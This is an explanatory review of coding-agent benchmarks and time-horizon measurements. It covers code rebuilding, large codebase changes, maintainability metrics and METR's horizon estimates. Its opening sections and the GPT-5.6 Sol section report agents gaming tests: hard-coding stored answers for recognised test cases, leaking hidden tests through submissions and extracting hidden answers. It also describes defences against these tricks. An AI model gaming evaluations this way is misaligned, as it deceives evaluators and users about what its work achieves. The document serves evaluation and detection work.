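In the most sophisticated case, an agent did substantial real work on a WebAssembly interpreter, then added a validity check that recognised the test cases and returned stored answers instead of applying the format's rules. The code looked like an ordinary checker, but it failed because the scorer rebuilt part of the testing system from the official specification, and the stored answers no longer matched the tests.

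The team treats its rates as minimums because an agent can tailor its code to the visible tests without leaving a trace in the record. The model that read the records may also have wrongly flagged some agents, such as one that opened a test file just to check the required output format. Such errors would inflate the 13.8% rate more than the 10.2% rate, which required a bypass in the finished work.

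None of the bypasses the audit identified earned credit, but it could have missed others. The team would have counted a missed bypass that earned credit as an honest success. Even for the identified bypasses, zero successes in 132 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (the 95% upper limit, using the standard approximation 3/*n*).

That result is partly due to work done before the release. The team told agents to look for ways to pass each task without solving it, then fixed what they found. The project's records list 12 such exploits. The benchmark's partial scores, which measure the share of tests passed, do not have the same protection. An attempt that earned no credit because of cheating can still have a high partial score.

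### MirrorCode's defences and what they leave open

MirrorCode scores each program in a separate sandbox, where wrappers around the original program fail, and it uses held-out tests, which a table of stored answers can't pass. To prevent interference with the scoring, it also compares the program's logged output with the original's output outside the environment where the agent worked.

Epoch AI also ran a red-team test in which it told agents to get a high score by cheating. None succeeded with the current scaffold. This is stronger evidence than a lack of cheating in ordinary runs, where the agents might not have tried. But the result applies only to the agents and scaffold tested, so the test needs repeating when a more capable model appears or the scaffold changes.

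These defences target deliberate shortcuts and are less useful for finding unintentional omissions. MirrorCode's held-out tests come from the same collection as its visible ones, so if the whole collection neglects some kind of input, a program can handle that input badly and still pass every test. Carlini's compiler did this with invalid programs on the suite its agents had used. *SpecBench*'s hidden tests deliberately differ from its visible ones and catch more of these problems, but they are also harder, so a low score on them doesn't show that the agent cheated.

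### Checks to ask for

No single check covers both recall and faking. This table lists what a reader can ask the person making the claim to provide.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for visible and hidden tests | Stored answers, and features that fail in combination | Memorised code |
| New tests written after the program was finished, with invalid input and combined features | Weaknesses that the original tests overlooked | Memorised code, and cases the new testers also overlook |
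| A test run on a clean machine without the original program | Wrappers, and reliance on files left on the agent's machine | Stored answers, if the tests are the visible ones |
| The full session record, read by a person or another model | Downloaded source code and interference with the tests | Recall, which leaves no command in the record |
| A comparison of the new code with the original | Source code copied word for word | The same logic in different words |
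| Solve rates for programs with and without signs of memorisation, matched by size | An average inflated by recall | Recall that the screen can't detect |
| A rebuild of a deliberately altered version | Reliance on the original's familiar behaviour | A remembered design that still fits the altered program |
| The number of versions produced and the rule for choosing one | A fake version chosen over a real one | Faults that all the versions share |

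A reader who has only the finished program and its published tests can start by changing the test inputs slightly to see whether the program still works, and by searching its files for the expected answers. Some fixed text, such as an error message, belongs in both the program and the tests, but the program shouldn't contain long stretches of output that depend on a particular test input.

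## Working in large existing codebases and keeping code maintainable

An agent that changes an existing codebase first has to work out how earlier developers organised it. CPython, the main implementation of Python, has more than a million lines of code. In 2020, three developers proposed replacing its parser, the part that works out the structure of a program from its text. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this proposal to show how much work remains after the design is agreed. Developers still had to decide how to connect the new parser to the existing components and how to add it without breaking anything else.

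A project also has conventions that few requests mention, such as which function prints warnings and where new tests belong. Code that ignores them may run correctly and still cause trouble for whoever changes it next.

### Searching code that doesn't fit in the context window

A longer context window lets a model read more code at once, but large systems are much bigger than the window. A million tokens hold about 100,000 lines of code, at roughly ten tokens per line. That is 4% of the average system in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, LoLBench, and less than 1% of the main codebase at Snowflake, a cloud data company.

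Filling the context window on every turn would also be expensive. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 averaged 166 turns and 17.7 million input tokens per LoLBench task, or about 107,000 tokens per turn. With a full million-token window on every turn, it would have processed more than nine times as many.

Instead, an agent typically lists the folders, searches for a word from the request, and opens the files that contain it. It then reads the functions those files use and the other code that uses those files. This works well when the request and the code use the same words. In LoLBench, the task descriptions contain only 7.3% of the names of the classes that need changing, so an agent often has to understand how the system works before it knows what to search for. A larger context window can still help, as it did in *EdgeBench*, because the agent can keep more of what it has found.

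Peng and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and scaffold. Agents spent 60.4% of their turns looking for relevant code while producing their initial solutions, but they still missed many of the files that the human developers had changed. Depending on the combination, they opened 46% to 86% of those existing files and edited 37% to 65% of them. Some of the missed files may not matter, because an agent can sometimes solve a task by changing different files.

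### Large changes in open-source systems

LoLBench has 100 tasks from 29 open-source systems, including CPython, the OpenJDK version of Java, and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. Each task pairs a written proposal with the change that developers merged. Peng and colleagues kept a pair only if the system had at least 50,000 lines and the change covered at least 1,000 lines in at least ten files. The proposal also had to come before the code and match exactly one merged change. A language model scored how well each proposal matched its change, and the team dropped the pairs with low scores. The remaining changes average 5,499 lines, but the median is 2,774 because a few very large changes raise the average.

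The agent gets one attempt of up to six hours, without internet access. To solve a task, it must pass tests of the new features and keep the existing tests passing. Opus 5 did best, solving 14% of the tasks with each of two scaffolds, out of the four it was tested in. No other model solved more than 5%. In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the tests of new features, so many of its failed attempts contained working parts.

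Agents also broke working code. No combination kept more than 81.1% of the existing tests passing, although an agent that changed nothing would have scored 100%. The score averages over individual tests, so a single mistake that stops a large project from compiling can cause thousands of failures. The failure rate therefore probably overstates how often agents cause damage, but such a mistake would stop all work on a real project until someone fixed it.

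Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of the human solution's files and a description of its interfaces to find out how much of the difficulty lay in working out what to change.

| Agent | Solved from the proposal alone | Solved with files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

The extra information covers both where to make the changes and part of how to design them, so the experiment can't show which helped more. Even with this information, the best agent failed about two thirds of the tasks.

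*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 tasks from 17 open-source projects in five programming languages. In each task, the agent receives an old version of a project and has two hours to add the features of the next release. The instructions it gets at the start describe about five separate targets, including the names of new functions, their default values and the errors they should raise. The median human solution changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files.

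Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39.1% of the RoadmapBench tasks, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 32.2% and GPT-5.4 with 29.6%. The weakest of the 13 models solved 5.2%. Opus 4.7 scored more than twice as high as Opus 5 did on LoLBench without the extra information, even though Opus 4.7 is the older model and the median change in RoadmapBench is larger. With the extra information, Opus 5 reached 34% on LoLBench, close to Opus 4.7's score. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, but both results suggest that a detailed specification matters more than the number of lines.

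Opus 4.7 also completed about 69% of the individual targets, weighted by their complexity. If it had an independent 69% chance of completing each of five targets, it would have solved only 16% of the tasks, so its successes were concentrated in certain upgrades. It solved nine of the 14 tasks about user interfaces and rendering, but only 11 of the 36 about machine learning and data.

Xu and colleagues chose projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, at least five releases and good release notes. They had agents of three different strengths try each task and kept only the tasks where the agents' scores could be told apart. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard for all three agents, so 39.1% isn't an estimate of how often Opus 4.7 could carry out a typical upgrade.

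### Snowflake's private codebase

Snowflake made its benchmark, SnowPR, from 65 changes that its engineers had merged. All but three come from a single repository with 17 million lines of non-test code, mostly in Java and C++. The company ran the test itself, partly to compare its coding agent, Cortex Code, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the code and the best-performing mode of Cortex Code are both private. One advantage of using private code is that models can't have seen it in public training data.

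Most of the tasks came from a search of 13,965 changes merged in one month. Simple rules narrowed these to 4,218 Java changes that came with new tests. A language model rated each for difficulty and for how fairly the tests could grade it. AI agents then inspected 384 of the top candidates and accepted 84, and people reviewed every task built from them. The other tasks, including those in C++, came from smaller searches.

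The best agent, Opus 5 in Cortex Code's unreleased mode, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. A user without hidden tests would not know which of the three attempts worked, so the success rate for single attempts is more relevant to everyday use. Across the agents, 80% of attempts at Java-only changes succeeded, compared with 55% for changes that involved both Java and C++. Snowflake lists only two tasks in the product area that spans both languages. If those are the only such changes, the 55% comes from repeated attempts at two tasks and is weak evidence about mixed-language work in general.

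| | LoLBench | RoadmapBench | SnowPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 from 29 systems | 115 from 17 projects | 65, nearly all from one company codebase |
| Human solution | Mean of 5,499 lines in 65 files | Median of about 3,700 lines in 51 files | Mean of 262 lines in 4 files |
| What the agent receives | A proposal with a high-level design | The behaviour and interfaces of about five targets | A description of what to build |
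| Best result | 14% solved (Opus 5) | 39.1% solved (Opus 4.7) | 62 of 65 solved at least once in three attempts (Opus 5) |

The largest codebase in the table has the highest score. An agent can work in 17 million lines if the change is small and the description is detailed enough for it to find the right place. Snowflake's selection also favours such changes, because the language model rejected changes whose tests required more than a description could specify. This makes the scoring fairer but removes many tasks in which an agent would have to discover an unstated convention.

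### Changes that pass the tests and still need work

All three benchmarks use automatic tests to decide whether a change succeeded. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared such tests with human judgement. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 18 real tasks from two mature open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then examined 15 of its changes by hand and concluded that none could be merged as it stood.

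Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar checks. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the tasks had taken the human developers. By that estimate, the agent's work could still save time, even though none of it was ready to use.

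METR advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously because the study was small. The 2026 follow-up is stronger evidence. It covered 296 contributions, according to The Decoder, and found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. However, the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the agents could not respond to reviewers' comments as a human contributor would. METR therefore does not claim that the result shows a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

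### Maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of review into a benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode*. It is another company-run test, since they work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks for the June version, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote the scoring criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed them.

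Blockers can cover more than whether the program works. An agent may fail one if it edits unrelated files or makes the program too slow. Another check runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't test the requested change. Where a criterion concerns style or design, a language model judges the code against the maintainer's description. The score for each attempt is:

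Score = 0 if the change fails any blocker; otherwise, the weighted share of all criteria that it meets

One task is to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same message, but the maintainer had made this a blocker. If someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of a multi-line warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

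Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and Grok 4.7 was third with 28.6%. These are average scores, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Because no attempt can score more than 100%, Opus 5.5 must have passed all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably more.

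Some of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. This is similar to the search problem in LoLBench, where agents often changed some of the relevant files and missed others. The stricter version also separated the models more clearly, with the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 growing from about 10 points on version 1.1 to about 28 on version 2.0.

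The choice of tasks strongly affects these percentages. In the June version, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The standard may also be higher than the one projects usually apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found overlooked cases in the merged code. Comparing agents with people would require scores for human contributors under the same criteria. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether a particular blocker is reasonable.

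### A search tool through five checkpoints

The LOG_WARNING criterion relies on a maintainer's prediction about future changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a program actually has to change. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight stages, called checkpoints. At every checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and must extend the program it wrote earlier. It starts a fresh session with only the files, so it loses any reasoning it did not write down. The agent cannot see the tests, and it chooses the program's internal design because the specifications describe only what the program should do.

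In the problem code_search, the agent builds a tool for searching through source code:

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or a regular expression, a standard notation for text patterns. It prints the position of each match.
2. It must now search JavaScript and C++ as well, and a search rule may apply to only some of the languages.
3. Users can search by the structure of the code. In a pattern such as print($X), the symbol $X stands for any single piece of code, and the tool must report what it matched. If $X appears twice, both places must contain the same text.
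4. The tool must support rules that select particular kinds of code, and it must be able to fix matches automatically.
5. It must also support Go, Rust and Java.

If the agent scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version, it has to find and rewrite them at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. An agent that keeps the details of each language in one place can add a new language without changing much else. The third checkpoint is a harder test of the design, because the tool now has to analyse code instead of just comparing text.

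Orlanski and colleagues show part of one solution at the last checkpoint. A single function, find_matches_in_file, had grown to 117 lines and held most of the program's decision logic. It chose between the kinds of rule, then looped through the matches, where it handled further special cases for structural patterns and selectors.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure this build-up with a quantity they call structural erosion. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds at least one more. The team gives every function *f* a "mass":

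mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines in f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

Erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 16, which gives the function a mass of 160. It also has ten 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, and their masses add up to 160. The program's erosion is 160/320, or 0.5.

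In another problem, forge, the main function in Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Its mass therefore rose from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. The last version had separate code for each of seven options. Because a user can type an option in two ways, each had two nearly identical branches, though one short helper function could have handled them all.

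Verbosity measures the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

Verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

The team wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as creating a variable that the program uses only once. A line that breaks several rules counts once.

Across all the models, erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python projects written mainly by people, and verbosity averaged 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects.

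The paper reports that erosion grows five times as fast in the agents' programs, but this result is less convincing because it compares growth per checkpoint with growth between sampled changes in a project's history. A checkpoint adds a major feature to a small, new program, while a change to an established project may affect only a few lines.

Simple instructions made the code much tidier. One prompt listed common kinds of wasteful code and told the agent to avoid them:

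| Model and prompt | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, tidy code | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, tidy code | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, tidy code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

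With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human project. Code quality still usually declined from one checkpoint to the next, though GPT-5.4's improved. Much of the untidiness in the main results therefore reflects how agents write code when they aren't asked to keep it clean. The plain prompt told them they only needed to solve the specification.

### If agents do the upkeep

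Programmers value tidy code mainly because people have to read and change it, so the usual standards might matter less if agents take over that work. METR thought this somewhat unlikely in 2025 because good structure and documentation seem useful to anyone working on a large project, though it noted that AI systems may remember more than people, type faster and cost less.

SlopCodeBench gives the idea some support, at least for small programs. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether a program's erosion at one checkpoint predicted the agent's pass rate and cost at the next. The correlation with the pass rate was −0.018, practically zero. The correlation with cost was 0.167, so erosion accounts for only about 3% of the variation in cost. The total number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

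In the experiment with prompts, tidier code also did not help any of the three models solve more checkpoints, and it cost more to produce. GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer of the 196. That drop may be partly chance, or the extra instructions may have distracted the agent from the specification, so it doesn't show that tidy code is harmful. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, reports a similar case on its later leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. Opus 5.5 solved 14.3% of the checkpoints at medium effort, with an erosion of 0.70, and 12.8% at a higher effort setting, with an erosion of 0.50.

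However, these programs are far smaller than the systems in LoLBench, and they go through at most eight checkpoints. An agent can read all or most of a small program before changing it, so poor organisation hinders it little. In a system of millions of lines, it has to search for the relevant code, and duplication gives it more places to find. For example, if the two branches for an option in forge both contain a bug, an agent has to repair both. The LoLBench results suggest that agents are already unreliable at this. ProgramBench's agents tended to put a whole program into a single file, but they never had to extend it afterwards.

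Even if untidy code got perfect results, people would still need to understand it while agents make so many mistakes. Sumner kept the structure of Bun's old code in the new version so that his team could still follow it. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's programs passed every test, including those for earlier features, at 16.3% of checkpoints, the highest share of any model. That standard is strict, because a single early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. But an agent maintaining code would have to find and fix its early mistakes, and when it fails to, a person has to read the code.

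## What the results say about human working time and general capability

Reports about AI-built programs often include how many weeks the work would have taken a person. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the biology toolkit gotree in 14 hours, and summaries usually add that a person would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The 14 hours were logged during the run, but the 2 to 17 weeks are an estimate. Readers then use such estimates to support much broader claims about the length of tasks AI agents can now complete, or how soon they could take over research.

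### Who estimated the weeks

The gotree range is how long Rein and his co-authors believe an engineer would need without AI. The range for the card games comes from Nikola Jurkovic, the METR researcher who ran that experiment. He thought he would need 2 to 8 weeks to make one of the games as good as the agent's version. Some of his colleagues roughly agreed, and others thought a person could do it faster.

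| | gotree | Slay the Spire or Balatro in a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2 to 17 weeks | 2 to 8 weeks |
| In hours, at 40 hours a week | 80 to 680 | 80 to 320 |
| Top of the range divided by the bottom | 8.5 | 4 |
| Whose time | An engineer without AI | The researcher himself |
| Standard of work | A full rebuild of the program | The quality the agent reached |

Jurkovic made his estimate of human working time in March. In July he found more faults in the recreated Slay the Spire but left the estimate unchanged. A person would need less time to write a program with those faults, so the estimate for that game is probably somewhat too high.

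Estimates of the work done in the gotree run range from two to 17 weeks, a difference of about three doublings. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every four months. Claiming 17 weeks rather than two therefore implies about a year more AI progress, even though both figures fit the same run.

The estimates also depend on who the estimator imagines doing the work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A biologist who had maintained gotree for years would probably rebuild it much faster than a good engineer who had never seen an evolutionary tree. Both estimates also cover only the copying, not the original design.

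### How METR turns task lengths into a horizon

METR's time horizon is a more systematic way to measure agents against human working time. METR collects tasks, measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do each one, and has a model attempt them all. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

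In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The number that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which is still a small share of the total.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes or run for days.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as:

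P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%.

### What a 12-hour horizon predicts for longer jobs

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that built the card games, at about 12 hours. Whether this conflicts with a job of 2 to 8 weeks depends on *k*. We can calculate a value for *k* from METR's first estimates for the previous model, Opus 4.5, which put its horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

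A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The formula gives the odds of success as (h / t)^k, so 4 = (289 / 27)^k and *k* is about 0.585. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds by about a third. The table applies the same *k* to a 12-hour horizon. For comparison, the last column assumes that the agent has the same chance of ruining the job in each hour of human work the task covers.

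| Time a person would need | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 67 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (1 week) | 33% | 10% |
| 80 hours (2 weeks) | 25% | 1% |
| 320 hours (8 weeks) | 13% | practically zero |
| 680 hours (17 weeks) | 9% | practically zero |

On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 would complete about one in four two-week tasks and one in eight eight-week tasks, so a single success on a task that long is consistent with a 12-hour horizon.

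This calculation assumes that the card games are typical of METR's tasks and that Jurkovic's estimate is correct. It also extends the curve far beyond most of the tasks METR used to fit it, and it uses another model's slope. If Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of two hours instead of 67 minutes, its chances would fall to 19% for the two-week task and 7% for the eight-week one.

Jurkovic counted the agent's first attempt at Slay the Spire and its second at Balatro as successes. If all three attempts were independent, the chance of succeeding at both games this way would be about 11% for two-week tasks and 3% for eight-week tasks. But success was more likely under his standard, which was looser than METR's. He had no strict criteria and accepted games with more than 20 faults between them, while METR's suite scores most tasks by fixed rules.

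The gotree results are harder to explain as luck, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt the program in several programming languages with almost no errors. If each attempt had a 9% to 25% chance of success, that many successes would be very unlikely. Either these newer models had much longer time horizons than Opus 4.6, or the estimate of human working time is too high, or gotree is easier for agents than most tasks of its length.

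The last column of the table supports the idea that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. If every hour carried the same risk of failure, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, not 27. Models fail more short tasks and complete more long ones than they would if the risk were constant. One would expect this if some short tasks are nearly impossible for a model and some long ones are fairly routine.

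### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed part of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

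The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR removed the attempts that involved cheating, which left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

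METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it says that 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. The first figure probably understates what Sol could do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The last figure overstates it, since Sol might have failed some of those tasks without cheating. METR also notes that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a different scaffold could have produced different figures.

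METR based its overall judgement on other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the 11.3-hour figure as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That comparison is valid only under the usual scoring method.

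In November, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, but if the horizon has reached 40 hours and success still falls at the same rate as tasks get longer, the chance of success would be about 40% for a two-week task and 23% for an eight-week one. The 12-hour illustration describes early 2026, and the calculation needs repeating for each new model.

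### How far the results generalise

People who have studied the same runs draw very different conclusions. Rein and his co-authors expect the abilities shown in MirrorCode to carry over to a codebase no model has seen. This is a fairly narrow claim. It means that agents could rebuild an unfamiliar program under the same conditions, which could be true even if they were poor at deciding what to build.

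Clark thinks the improvement in coding may matter less than agents' ability to "self-orient", meaning to learn an unfamiliar system by giving it inputs and watching the outputs. If agents can do this in general, the result would extend well beyond programming.

Other results suggest that the ability depends heavily on help. Without example tests, ProgramBench's agents usually stopped too early. In *GameReplica*, agents had no manual and copied the games' appearance much more accurately than their rules. MirrorCode's programs were also partly familiar to the models, which had the documentation and had probably seen the source code. An experiment with a newly invented program and no manual would test Clark's interpretation more directly.

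Jurkovic is the most cautious of the three, although his results surprised him. He doesn't think his experiment alone supports conclusions about game development or time horizons. He thinks recreating an existing game probably takes much more engineering than taste, game design or balancing. Testing whether agents can design games would require asking them for a new one and finding out whether people enjoy it.

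Naam objects that benchmarks need answers a computer can check, so they favour clear-cut work over the messier kind people do in their jobs. MirrorCode is an extreme example, because the original program defines everything the new one should do. A person rebuilding gotree would benefit from this too, but would still need weeks to write the 40 or so commands one after another, while an agent can write and test code very quickly. A job can therefore take a person a long time mainly because it involves a lot of typing and checking, which are the parts agents speed up most.

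### Many short jobs or one long one

If the last objection is right, a long coding task may show little more than success at many short ones. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to find out. A tester divides a long task into stages and decides in advance what counts as completing each one. The same agent then attempts every stage separately, starting from a point where the earlier stages are already correct. If *qᵢ* is its chance of completing stage *i*, the predicted chance for the whole task is the product of all the stages:

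P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Finally, the agent attempts the full task from the beginning, and the tester compares the two success rates:

Residual = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In their example, an agent has to make four repairs and has an 80% chance of making each, so the predicted chance of making all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If it succeeds 41% of the time, the residual is zero, and results on the short tasks fully predict the result on the long one. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the residual is about 1.41, and something about the long attempt has made the work harder. For instance, the agent may have damaged the code in an earlier repair or lost track of the goal.

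The residual can also be negative, which would mean that the agent did better on the whole job than on its separate parts. This is plausible for gotree because an agent that has written a reliable routine for reading tree files can use it in dozens of commands, and a failed test in one command may reveal a mistake that affects others.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues report no residuals of their own and found no existing study that followed their whole procedure. But some studies have made part of the comparison, and they show that agents often do worse when they have to build on their own work. ChainSWE gave agents 304 bugs from 54 projects, arranged in 100 sequences. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all earlier bugs had been correctly fixed for them, and 36.5% when they continued from their own repairs. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate development steps, but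 the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38.03%.

These gaps suggest that how an agent handles its own earlier mistakes affects its performance on long tasks. Other differences could also contribute to them, since a clean starting point can reveal how someone solved the previous stage, and separate attempts may have a larger total budget. The gaps are not residuals, because neither study multiplied the separate results to predict success on a whole sequence.

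*SWE-Marathon* shows how hard it is to find the cause. None of the 71 attempts that used compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. At the same success rate, the chance of 71 straight failures would be about one in 700, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But compaction may not have caused the failures, because agents that are already stuck tend to run longer, and long runs need compaction. The Slay the Spire run also relied on compaction, and it produced a mostly playable game.

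Peng, Lyu and colleagues also distinguish the number of stages in a task from how many of them depend on one another in sequence, though both make the task longer. A hundred unrelated name changes make a long job in which almost no step depends on another. Changing how a program stores its data, then the code that reads the data, and then every program that uses that code takes fewer steps, but each step relies on the one before.

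Two tasks that take a person the same number of weeks can differ greatly in how much of the work splits into parts that an agent can finish and check separately. Much of the work in the card games splits this way. Balatro's 150 jokers each need a rule, for example, and most of those rules don't depend on other jokers. Gotree similarly has many separate commands, though both programs also need a shared structure underneath. For someone applying these results to another project, the first consideration is how much of that project can be divided in this way.

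### Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often the company's agents complete real tasks its researchers give them, grouped by the estimated time a human would need. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

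The first two rows of this table come from OpenAI. The other two are calculated from them with the formula for METR's curve, using the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the typical length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length with 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
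| Task length with 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These calculated lengths are rough, because the curve can always be made to fit two points exactly and most of the lengths lie outside the range of the data. But a 50% horizon of about two hours is far below the working week that Faisal reports for METR's tasks.

Naam also estimates a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success for agents at OpenAI, after adjusting in their favour for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. He says that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, and that the gap is growing.

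How fast the gap appears to grow depends partly on the success rate used. In the table, the 80% length barely changes in seven months, which fits Naam's argument. But the 50% length grows 2.6 times, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than in METR's original chart. The agents improved most on longer tasks, but they may still fail at shorter ones for reasons a better model can't always overcome, such as a vague request.

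Better agents may not explain the whole trend, either. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. That could bias the figures in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more of it, which raises the success rate, but researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder work, which lowers it.

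The comparison with METR's horizon is inexact for two other reasons. OpenAI's researchers are specialists, so a task that takes them three hours might take a generally skilled programmer a day or more. OpenAI's definition also counts a task as a failure if a person had to step in once, even if the agent did nearly everything. Such interventions were common in September, when more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

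Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further figures for August to October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of these differences.

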